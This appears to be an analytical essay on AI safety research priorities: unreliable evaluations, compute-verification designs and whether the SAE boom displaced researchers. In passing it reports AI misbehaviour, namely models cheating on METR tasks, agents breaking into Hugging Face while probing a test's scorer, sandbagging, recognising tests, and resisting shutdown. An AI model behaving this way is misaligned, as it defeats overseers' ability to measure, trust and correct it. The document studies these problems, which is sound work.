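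### Many tests and few studies of them

Arb Research sorted the 183 evaluation outputs in its 2025 survey into twelve categories. Most of the categories concern something a model might do, such as deceive people, copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. The largest, with 57 outputs, covers attempts to provoke current models into misbehaving. No category covers validity or measurement error. The closest are tests of whether models can distinguish a test from real use (11 outputs) and whether they deliberately underperform (9). These mainly establish that a problem exists, and an evaluator still has to decide how to interpret a score from a model that recognises the test.

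Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) is the best-known call for this missing work. It argued that companies were starting to base safety decisions on tests that weren't reliable enough to support them, and that laws might soon do the same. It collected examples of scores that depend on trivial details. In one study, small changes in question formatting moved open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could change a score by about five points.

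Full ability was just as hard to measure. Google announced a record for its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, using a new prompting method. GPT-4 still scored higher when both models used an older method. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat Google's record with another prompting method. The ranking depended on how the models were prompted, so a poor result might only mean that nobody had yet found the right prompt.

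Apollo Research compared AI evaluations with aviation, where pioneers first tried to get planes to fly and statistical safety standards arrived only after about 1960. In a mature field, an evaluator could state how much of the possible input range a test covers, and perhaps that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening under normal use. Apollo wanted government science agencies, AI safety institutes and the large AI companies to pay for the work.

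The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported the call but warned of the risk of "reinventing the wheel". Psychologists and designers of school examinations have studied test validity for about a century, and few of them work in AI safety. So some of the people this agenda needed were outside the field, where a boom in interpretability could neither attract nor displace them.

Relevant work has appeared since, but it is scattered. Arb Research's survey includes a 2025 paper on testing capabilities more rigorously by tampering with models, filed under methods for removing knowledge, and another on the difficulties of evaluating a deception detector, filed under Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda and two colleagues wrote the second, so some evaluation science came from interpretability researchers. The survey also lists underelicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability,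 among the criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Underelicitation was one of Apollo's main complaints almost two years earlier.

### What weak measurement cost by 2026

METR's time horizon, one of the most cited measures of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long. If a model completes three of those five, and each counts as one independent trial, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

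Cheating by models made the problem worse. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. UK AISI and others estimated in 2026 that horizons were doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate a factor of 24 is about 18 months of progress. A safety rule that took effect at a horizon of 40 hours would have applied to the model under two of the three scorings.

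Governments were already acting on judgements about what such models could do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided its capabilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. A month after METR's measurement, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring program worked.

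The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a simpler fault in its tests, some of which reject correct solutions. The benchmark gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks the model's fix with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had this fault. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark. If their tests reject every correct fix, a score above about 84% would suggest that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI did find that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Its audits that year also found many flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

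Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the same problems across the industry. Leading models were reaching the top of the available benchmarks, companies were disclosing less, and independent testers could not always confirm what developers reported.

### Whether more researchers would have helped

More researchers could probably have caught the SWE-bench errors earlier. The faulty tests were in the benchmark from the start, and patient programmers could find them without access to an unreleased model. But people had already screened the tasks once, which is what "Verified" refers to, so the extra researchers would have needed to be more thorough than the first screeners.

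The contamination is harder to blame on a lack of research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) had already described how the answers to a public benchmark end up in training data collected from the internet. It also listed remedies, such as putting a unique string in every file so that developers can filter it out, writing new questions of the same difficulty, or keeping the test private. Each has drawbacks, but companies kept reporting scores on public tests when they could have known the risk.

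METR's ceiling comes mostly from the labor that long tasks require. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of 128 hours would require 20 × 3 × 128 = 7,680 hours, or nearly four years of one person's full-time work, not counting task design. With horizons doubling every four months, 128-hour tasks stay useful for only a year longer than 16-hour tasks, and the next year's set would take eight times as many hours. A bigger team would only have delayed the ceiling.

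How to score a model that cheats is a question of method, and a few people thinking about it in 2024 might have produced an agreed rule by 2026 if they had foreseen the problem. Apollo Research had a fairly long list of open questions about coverage, bias and statistical significance, but none concerned models that cheat or recognise a test. A larger group that followed the list would have spent much of its time on the wording of prompts. Some of that work would still be useful, but what evaluators most needed to know changed as the models did.

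Adding people may help least with test recognition. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and making the test more realistic helps only until the next model recognises the new version. One Google DeepMind employee wrote in July 2026 that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but added, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

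### Access, credit and employers

Some of this work needs access that outsiders lack. Reuel and colleagues describe how companies' public interfaces are too limited for much independent research and how black-box tests can give misleading results. Companies also replace models without notice, which stops anyone from repeating an experiment. But researchers can study faulty tasks, statistical error and sensitivity to wording on models that anyone can download, so lack of access explains only part of the neglect.

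Academic rewards may also favour building benchmarks over discrediting them. A new benchmark gains a citation whenever someone reports a score on it, while a paper that discredits a benchmark loses readers as people stop using that benchmark. Apollo Research credits academics with creating most of the benchmarks that drove progress in machine learning, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

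It was also unclear who would employ a specialist in validity. Testing organisations have to produce results on each new model, and an AI company has little reason to pay for a study that might show that its own safety tests are worthless. Governments that restrict models have more reason to pay for one, but these restrictions are recent.

The SAE boom was a small part of what held evaluation science back. The researchers who joined the boom already had most of the skills for this work and could have contributed almost at once. But the evaluation organisations had about a hundred staff of their own, and moving a tenth of them from building tests to studying tests would have given the agenda ten full-time people without anybody leaving interpretability.

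### The range of technical governance problems

Reuel and colleagues separate technical governance from alignment because technical governance doesn't aim to make any system safer directly. They group its problems under six headings: assessing systems, giving outsiders access, verifying claims, securing systems against theft and misuse, turning legal goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the industry. The necessary skills range from cryptography to chip design.

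One problem is finding out where an AI chip is, because smugglers can evade export controls once a chip has left the country. A trusted server could send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The difficulty is stopping someone from extracting the chip's secret key and answering from another machine.

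Another problem is proving that the model a company sells is the one that auditors tested. Auditors could run their tests on protected hardware that issues a certificate for the exact version tested, and a customer's software could check each answer against that certificate. But protected hardware is slower, and companies change their models more often than anyone can audit them.

Lawmakers have sometimes set requirements before the tools to meet them existed. Reuel and colleagues judged that the methods of 2024 could not meet the European Union AI Act's requirements on identifying AI-generated content. Hidden watermarks worked reasonably well in images and audio but much less well in text.

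### Verifying a limit on training runs

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than about 10^25 operations to train a model without approval. An inspector who reruns parts of a declared training run learns nothing about runs that nobody declared. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system to cover both:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip pauses and copies the part of the model in its memory. It keeps a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them.
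2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so the inspector knows who owns each one.
4. The inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering, reads the fingerprints, and asks the developer which training run produced them.
5. The two sides check, on a computer they both trust, that the recorded run leads to those fingerprints. The inspector can then tell how much computation it used.

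A developer who hides a run must either explain a fingerprint that matches no record or hide the chips themselves.

The number of inspections depends on how many chips the forbidden run occupies. Take a company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A run of 10^25 operations spread over a year would need only 314 of them, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.00314 chance of belonging to it. The chance that such a chip has stored at least one fingerprint in the past 30 days is 0.95. With 771 inspections a year, the chance of catching the run is

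1 − (1 − 0.00314 × 0.95)^771 ≈ 0.90.

Bigger runs take fewer inspections to catch, and one about 13 times as large would take only 60. Shavit estimated that covering every chip in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The guarantee holds only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from the first half could also come from a run that stayed within the limit.

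Several steps lacked a solution. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector can check only part of it, and Reuel and colleagues cite later work in which forgeries that took little computation passed some of the proposed checks. A chip that simulates the climate is hard to distinguish from one that trains a model. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and both governments would have to trust the software inside the new ones.

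*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) avoids that last problem by monitoring the cables instead of the chips. A device at the edge of the data centre computes a hash of everything that goes in or out, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Optical splitters let the company see what the inspector receives. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the company must supply the matching data and show that its declared work produced that data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

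A cheating company could still smuggle out results by varying the timing of its messages or hiding information in their address fields. The device therefore re-times the messages and overwrites the free fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The design would stop a company from extracting the results of a secret training run, but it can't reveal a data centre that nobody knows about.

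### What existed in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter said that the world lacked such tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the letter asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories included Neel Nanda, Jan Leike and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Some of the people most responsible for the popular agendas therefore wanted tools that those agendas weren't designed to produce.

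The letter was right about tested technical tools, although plenty of designs existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the options into six layers. Three depend on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could use these fairly quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, or sensors such as power meters. The researchers expect a determined state to get round all three until they are developed much further.

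Small teams had begun to build parts of these verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for repeating a data centre's declared computations, which uses cable taps and one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, was running H100 servers as a test bed, where a government-funded team tried to defeat the verification methods and published its results, including the failures. Amodo was promoting its own field, but it claimed only to have pilots. Cankaya and colleagues had a design and thought a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

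The designs also only partly fit the request. Shavit dealt with the size of training runs, while the letter concerned AI systems that do AI research. A company could speed up its research by running thousands of copies of an existing model without starting a training run above the limit. Amodo suggests that inspectors might instead verify that certain chips only run models and never train them, or that the model doing a company's research has passed agreed tests. Verifying that a model passed is of little use if the tests are poor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that many important properties might stay impossible to verify even with perfect security, because the science of evaluations was at an early stage. The neglect of evaluation science therefore also limited what technical governance researchers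 could achieve.

### Why the tools came late

Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of development. One of the quicker options was a secure processor attached to existing chips, and they thought a team could design and test one version of it in under two years. If a well-funded team had started when they wrote, in November 2024, it might have had a processor ready to install by the end of 2026. Both worked at MIRI, which had ended its agent foundations programme that June, so technical governance may have gained a little from the cut to theory.

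The work was short of people and money. Participants at a meeting on verification called the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding", according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The interpretability boom probably explains little of the shortage of talent. Reuel and colleagues match their open problems to readers' backgrounds, and they direct people from applied machine learning to reliable evaluations and access to models, but not to any verification problems. They direct cryptographers, hardware engineers and security specialists to the problem of checking what chips have computed. They list software engineers for that problem too, and some of the many who entered AI safety through training programmes could have helped. Cankaya was affiliated with MATS, so at least one large programme had a route into this work.

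Low academic credit is a weaker explanation here than for evaluation science. Shavit did his work at Harvard, and a major machine learning conference accepted the paper by Cankaya and colleagues. Early designs also didn't need access to a company's models. Building a working system is harder because it takes engineers, racks of expensive chips and eventually the cooperation of chipmakers, and no single kind of employer had reason to provide all of these. Much of the published work came from universities, think tanks and non-profits, which rarely manufacture devices.

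Political demand was probably the main constraint. Governments won't restrict their own companies without a way to check on their rivals, and few people will pay for the checks while no agreement is in sight. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China were retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) argues that research can break this deadlock, because cheaper and more secure verification makes agreements easier to reach. If this is right, extra researchers would have been most valuable before there was demand for their work, though they would have had to guess what to build. Amodo still needed companies and governments to specify which claims mattered most, since some tools can verify only one kind of rule.

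By the summer of 2026, there was demand for verification. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that none could risk slowing down alone. Verification is meant to solve this problem. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposed developing verification faster, alongside extending America's lead over China.

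Some people would rather nobody built these tools. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use chip monitoring for surveillance, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could concentrate power. When the letter appeared, some of its opponents said that even laying the groundwork for an agreement was a step towards international tyranny. Someone who shares that fear won't see the shortage of verification researchers as a loss.

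## What entrants would have worked on instead

Hardly anyone has asked researchers who joined the SAE boom whether they would otherwise have worked on evaluation science or theory, though they are the people most likely to know. Training programmes ask alumni whether the programme changed their careers, and funders ask what brought people into the field. An answer such as "I would have worked on AI safety anyway" could refer to debate, policy or more interpretability. The evidence about agendas is therefore indirect, and comes from stray remarks in surveys, what researchers did when enthusiasm for SAEs fell, and how readily scientists change topic.

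### What alumni report

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, in a job or independently. The same share said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend.

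Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and 78% of those were working on alignment. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. The publications figure is also hard to interpret, because "possibly" could mean a one-in-five chance.

Only a few answers concern what people would have done instead, and they came in reply to a question about whether MATS had done any harm. One person would have spent more time learning to program and later done some agent foundations work. This person said the programming would not have been useful at ARC, Paul Christiano's research group, so they may have moved from one kind of theory to another. A second person probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. A third would have stayed in a job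 as a machine learning engineer. Three answers are too few to support an estimate, but they cover most of the possibilities.

A fourth alumnus planned to find a way to break neural networks into meaningful parts. This would let interpretability get started properly, which would let agent foundations and then alignment get started. This person would count under interpretability if entrants were sorted by method, but might count under agent foundations if they were sorted by purpose.

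The four cohorts also finished before the SAE boom began in late 2023, so their answers relate to the earlier growth of interpretability. MATS ran a newer survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents from nearly all its cohorts. It warns that replying was voluntary and that successful alumni were more likely to reply. In the published summary, MATS plays down skills as a benefit of the programme, but the summary's own table puts improved skills first, with 32 mentions against 30 for a stronger CV. For one cohort of 18 respondents, the table lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so at least one of those columns probably doesn't measure where people work now.

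ARENA surveys participants at the start and end of each course. The 33 people on its fourth course, in autumn 2024, rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.7 out of 10 on arrival and 8.2 on leaving, although two became less sure. The 29 people on its seventh course, in early 2026, went from 8.3 to 8.7. Most had evidently decided on safety before they came. In the 2026 group, 15 people named interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum and four named evaluations. These choices reflect how much they enjoyed a week of teaching, and they might have preferred a topic that ARENA didn't teach.

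The organisers of an introductory alignment course in 2022 came closest to separating additional entrants from people who would have entered the field anyway. They looked up the careers of all 342 people they admitted. When the course began, 18 were already working on AI safety, and about two years later 123 were doing so more or less full-time. Of the 105 new people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted a career in AI safety. The organisers believe that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. By that estimate, the course added at most about a fifth of the people who moved into safety work after it, and probably helped the rest enter sooner.

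That estimate usefully covers people who didn't answer a survey. But wanting a career in safety in 2022 didn't guarantee getting one, so some of the 85 may also be additional. The organisers were judging their own course, and the whole field was growing at the time. They also estimated the effect of a course, not of a method boom, and an additional entrant from a general course might have picked any agenda afterwards.

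Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey covered a broader group, including staff at AI companies and people early in their careers. Its 329 respondents named the main influences on their career paths. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists several reasons for caution, which its author tries to correct for. The survey team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations whose work the survey was meant to assess, and respondents may have thought first of programmes that Coefficient Giving funded. The answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, before the SAE boom. The published results rank influences such as programmes and organisations, but don't show which agendas respondents gave up.

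### How far to trust the programmes' figures

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published about their own results. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs large introductory courses, said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't publish a definition of such a role or the number of graduates.

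Thomas-Walters thinks the most important number in the MATS survey is the 30% who would have come unpaid. People that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway, so a programme that selects for motivation may be credited with what its applicants would have done without it. Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers faster, whether or not they would have entered the field eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

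Both could be right, but the motivated 30% matter to herding for a different reason. People who would have worked on safety anyway are the ones a boom can draw away from another safety agenda. So the better a programme is at finding committed people, the less credit it deserves for enlarging the field and the more its choice of topics matters.

Thomas-Walters also points out that placing someone in a job enlarges the field only if the employer couldn't have found someone equally good. The same holds for an agenda. If a team studying the validity of tests has one vacancy and ten good applicants, losing one of them to an SAE project barely affects the team. No programme she checked had published evidence on this. Gathering it would mean asking employers as well as alumni.

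### What applicants will accept

People's choices during an application are a little more informative than their recollections. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS asked applicants to tick every research track that interested them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the totals for 2,203 people:

| Track | Applicants | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 |
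| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 |

The track totals add up to far more than the 2,203 applicants because people ticked 1.6 tracks each on average. The empirical and theory totals alone come to 2,370, so at least 167 people ticked both. Almost a third of applicants were open to theory and a sixth to technical governance, which makes it harder to claim that nobody in the applicant pool would have considered those agendas. But ticking a box doesn't commit an applicant to that track, and the theory track is broader than agent foundations. The offers are also sorted by the boxes people ticked, so the 36 offers in the theory row may include some from empirical mentors.

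Applicants who got further in the selection process ranked the mentors' streams they wanted to join. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted offers, and 40 of them joined their first choice. Another 26 joined their second or third. The remaining 42 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower or hadn't listed, in many cases because they hadn't submitted a list. Two streams can belong to the same agenda, so someone in a fifth-choice stream may still be doing the kind of work they wanted. Even so, a good share of entrants will work on something other than their favourite topic if that is where they can get a place.

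Rejected applicants often reapply, too. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of that summer's applicants, about 26%, had applied before. They had kept trying for at least several months, presumably while doing something else, and nobody has published what that was.

### After DeepMind changed course

Researchers who leave a fading method choose their next project when that method no longer attracts them. The clearest chance to observe this came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, using one classifier trained on SAE features and a linear probe trained on the model's raw internal activity. The simpler linear probe did better, including on requests unlike those in its training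 data. The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research, though it still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model's behaviour.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues gave up complete reverse engineering of neural networks as their main goal. They planned instead to start from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, test their progress on measurable tasks, and use the simplest method that worked, even if it involved no interpretability.

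The work that Arb Research lists for 2025, read alongside the same people's earlier papers, shows where some prominent researchers went:

- Lewis Smith, who led the post on negative results, was one of Nanda's two co-authors on the deception-detector paper, which is evaluation science.
- Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the design of two improved kinds of SAE, worked with Nanda on reports that models resist being shut down. They found that the resistance went away when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.
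- Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's main SAE study, stayed in interpretability and trained language models with most of their connections removed, so that their computations would be easier to follow.
- Jack Lindsey, who had worked on relatives of SAEs at Anthropic, came to lead its "model psychiatry" team and studied whether models can report on their own internal states.

Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, the two SAE researchers who worked on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, bring the total to six researchers. Three of the six did some work on an agenda that critics call neglected, and none turned to agent foundations or technical governance. All six were already successful, and their names come from a list of people who still publish safety research, so anyone who left for an ordinary software job would be missing.

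The DeepMind researchers also moved as a team and kept the same employer and salaries. An independent researcher living on a grant for SAE work would have found it much harder to spend six months learning something else. The team's choices are better evidence of what its skills allowed than of what each member would have chosen in 2023, because by 2025 the boom had given them experience and a reputation.

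At the end of 2024, Daniel Tan explained in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that he was leaving the detailed study of models' internal workings for more empirical work on how they behave. Within two months he was a lead researcher on the paper that introduced emergent misalignment, which helped start the next boom. He later worked on inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Tan's move doesn't look like herding, because he explained his reasons before most people changed direction. But the researchers who followed him into emergent misalignment might have been copying, and some of them had probably also come from interpretability.

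SAEs also carried over into research on emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (listed by Arb Research) used them to find the internal features behind it. When one popular method overlaps this much with the next, a researcher can follow fashion for years and switch topics with little effort, and the neglected agendas may gain little when a boom ends.

Newcomers' options changed soon afterwards. The seventh ARENA course still taught SAEs in January 2026. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder and a member of the DeepMind team, then wrote a chapter of exercises on emergent misalignment and on interpreting models that reason in steps. ARENA also added material on "pragmatic interpretability" and on controlling potentially untrustworthy AI systems. A student who would have spent a week on SAEs in 2024 will probably spend part of that time on these topics,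 without having judged SAEs.

Some people left the field, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso. MATS (2026) lists his stream as one of three that dropped out before or during its summer programme. When a mentor leaves, the stream's places for newcomers are also lost, and a count of departing researchers would not include them.

### The cost of changing agenda

MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and organisation leaders in the winter and spring of 2024 about the people safety teams needed, and described three types of researcher in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Most organisations wanted iterators, who are strong experimentalists and make steady progress on an agenda someone else has defined. The other two types were connectors, who develop new ideas and link theory to experiments, and amplifiers, who make other researchers more productive by managing them.

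An iterator should be able to change experimental agendas fairly easily, since the daily work is much the same. The DeepMind team's work on deception detectors is an example. Agent foundations needs connectors, or people with unusual mathematical ability, and an iterator who moves there has to learn a different job. A boom that mostly trains iterators may take few people from theory, although it might also persuade a potential connector to become an iterator, because employers want iterators. The interviews can't settle this, because they record the needs of existing teams, and teams that do experimental work will naturally ask for experimentalists.

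MATS's analysis of its applications found smaller differences between experimental agendas. Interpretability mentors gave most weight to mathematics and research skill. Mentors working on oversight and on controlling untrusted models cared more about software engineering and the ability to work with others, while those who build tests of capabilities weighted the technical skills about evenly. It is unclear whether these preferences are justified. Features of an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and a coding test that predicted who would get in did not predict how well they did. Someone an interpretability mentor chose for mathematical skill might therefore do well in oversight.

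In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics. Scientists were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to their existing work, and he estimated that getting them to change topic even slightly takes substantial extra funding. But the offers also attracted more productive scientists, which may have made up for this cost.

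A larger study of scientific articles and patents, *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work tends to have. The move may not cause all of the lower impact, because researchers who move may differ from those who stay. For example, their previous project may have failed.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States, a sudden change that American mathematicians hadn't chosen. The newcomers were concentrated in some fields and nearly absent from others. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians tended to move out of the fields where the newcomers arrived. Crowding pushed them away more strongly than the chance to learn from the newcomers attracted them. In an earlier paper, Borjas and Doran had found that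 Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviet programme published less, and that more of them stopped publishing.

The American mathematicians' response was almost the opposite of herding, and it suggests that crowding can correct itself. But the emigrants competed for a roughly fixed number of university jobs, whereas a boom in AI safety brings new jobs, supervisors and money. Interpretability could therefore become crowded without giving anyone much reason to leave. Once funding for a method stops growing, newcomers might behave more like the American mathematicians.

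Established scientists in these studies also had far more to lose by changing topic than a newcomer who has spent three months on SAEs. A biologist may need new equipment, collaborators and a new reputation, while a newcomer to interpretability mainly needs a new supervisor. The studies probably overstate how hard it is to move between experimental safety agendas, but they may be about right for someone with a doctorate in machine learning who wants to take up agent foundations.

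### Plausible ranges

The formulas for the cost of a boom depend on the share of entrants it displaced (d), how well entrants suit another agenda (f) and the share who would stay if someone steered them there (r). No source measures any of these directly, but the evidence rules out some values.

Displacement depends on the chance that an entrant would have worked on AI safety anyway and the chance that they would then have chosen the neglected agenda. For people in training programmes, the first chance is plausibly between 30% and 80%. The lower figure is the share of MATS alumni who would have come unpaid, and the upper is roughly the share of the 2022 course's new safety workers who had already wanted a safety career. The chance is probably lower for people who taught themselves from online tutorials, whom none of these surveys cover.

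The second chance is mostly guesswork. For agent foundations it might be as low as 1%, its share of technical staff at safety organisations, or as high as 10%, since almost a third of MATS applicants selected theory but most theory isn't agent foundations. That gives a displacement between 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. For technical governance, 2% to 17% is reasonable, with the upper figure taken from MATS applicants. Evaluation science and scalable oversight draw on the same skills as interpretability, so 10% to 40% for the two together seems possible.

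| Agenda | Displaced (d) | Fit (f) | Would stay if steered (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation science and scalable oversight | 3–32% | 0.6–1 | 70–90% |
| Technical governance | 1–14% | 0.2–0.7 | 50–80% |
| Agent foundations | under 1–8% | 0–0.3 | 20–60% |

The ranges for fit rest on even less evidence. The moves by the DeepMind team and by Engels and Kantamneni support a high value for the experimental agendas, but those people are much better researchers than the average entrant. Fit in technical governance varies by task, since a programmer could help build software that checks training records but would be of little use in designing a tamper-proof chip. The low values for agent foundations are averages, and a few entrants with strong mathematics would score far higher.

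The best available figure for retention is from MATS, which made offers to 126 people. Of these, 108 (86%) accepted, although many of them didn't get their first choice. These were funded places at a well-known programme, and fewer people would accept an unfunded move. The agent foundations range reflects the shortage of jobs and supervisors as much as entrants' preferences. It would rise if a large employer started hiring newcomers for that work.

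Assuming 20% displacement is therefore within the range for evaluation science and oversight together, but too high for agent foundations alone. If SAEs had drawn a fifth of their researchers from agent foundations, more of the field's applicants and alumni would probably mention it.

### A study that could narrow them

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people a programme accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar, because selection near the borderline is partly luck. She cites a case in which a senior researcher rated 60 junior ones early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings rose or fell by an average of more than a point out of ten. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

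Her design would measure a programme's effect on its participants, and with one change it could also measure displacement. Researchers would take applicants whose first choice was an interpretability stream and compare what those who got a place and those who just missed were working on 18 months later. If those who missed out took up evaluation science or theory, that would be evidence of displacement, whereas if they went back to ordinary software jobs, that would be evidence that the method had attracted additional entrants.

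Some rejected applicants would carry on with interpretability alone or reapply, as a quarter of MATS applicants do, so the study would understate both effects. Following applicants from 2023, when interest was growing, and from 2026, after it had faded, would help separate the effect of the boom from the effect of rejection. Someone who doesn't know which applicants were accepted should classify the outcomes, using categories fixed beforehand.

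MATS already has most of the data. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list, besides the 126 who got offers. If about half of each group would otherwise be working on a given outcome, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/126 + 0.25/63) ≈ 0.077,

so the study would reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points. Among applicants who had ticked theory, 36 got offers and 39 were on the waiting list, which raises the detectable difference to about 32 points. Technical governance had only five on the waiting list, too few to study. Pooling five cohorts of this size would bring the detectable difference for the whole group down to about 10 points, which is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to combine their data. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* also suggests following the alumni of several programmes over time.

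A sharper version would compare people just above a score cut-off with people just below it. MATS has such a cut-off for applicants to its empirical track, but it comes at an early stage, and mentors almost never chose people who had only just passed it. So passing it changes too little about a person's career for the comparison to reveal much. The waiting list is a better dividing line, although mentors' opinions decide who is on it.

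Kidd doubted that MATS could randomise places. Its mentors are volunteers who won't work with fellows they didn't choose, and he thinks advanced AI may be so close that a weaker cohort would be a serious loss. Thomas-Walters replied that her design needs no randomisation because it uses scores and career outcomes that already exist. She noted that programmes would need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis, before using their application data this way.

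An organiser of another training programme raised a different problem. He expects the best three people in a group of 15 to matter more than the other 12 combined, and thinks nobody comparable narrowly misses out. Thomas-Walters answered that such people were the most likely to enter the field without help. But their choice of agenda also matters most, so a study of borderline applicants could find little displacement even if the boom had drawn one exceptional theorist away from other work. Detecting that would require interviews with the strongest alumni.

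Programmes could collect better evidence with little effort by asking on the application form what applicants would work on if their preferred agenda were not available, and whether they would still want to work on AI safety. Applicants would answer before anyone knows who will get a place. They might exaggerate their commitment to please the selectors, so the programme should keep the answers from mentors until it has made its decisions. Comparing rejected applicants' answers with what they went on to do would show how far to trust the answers.
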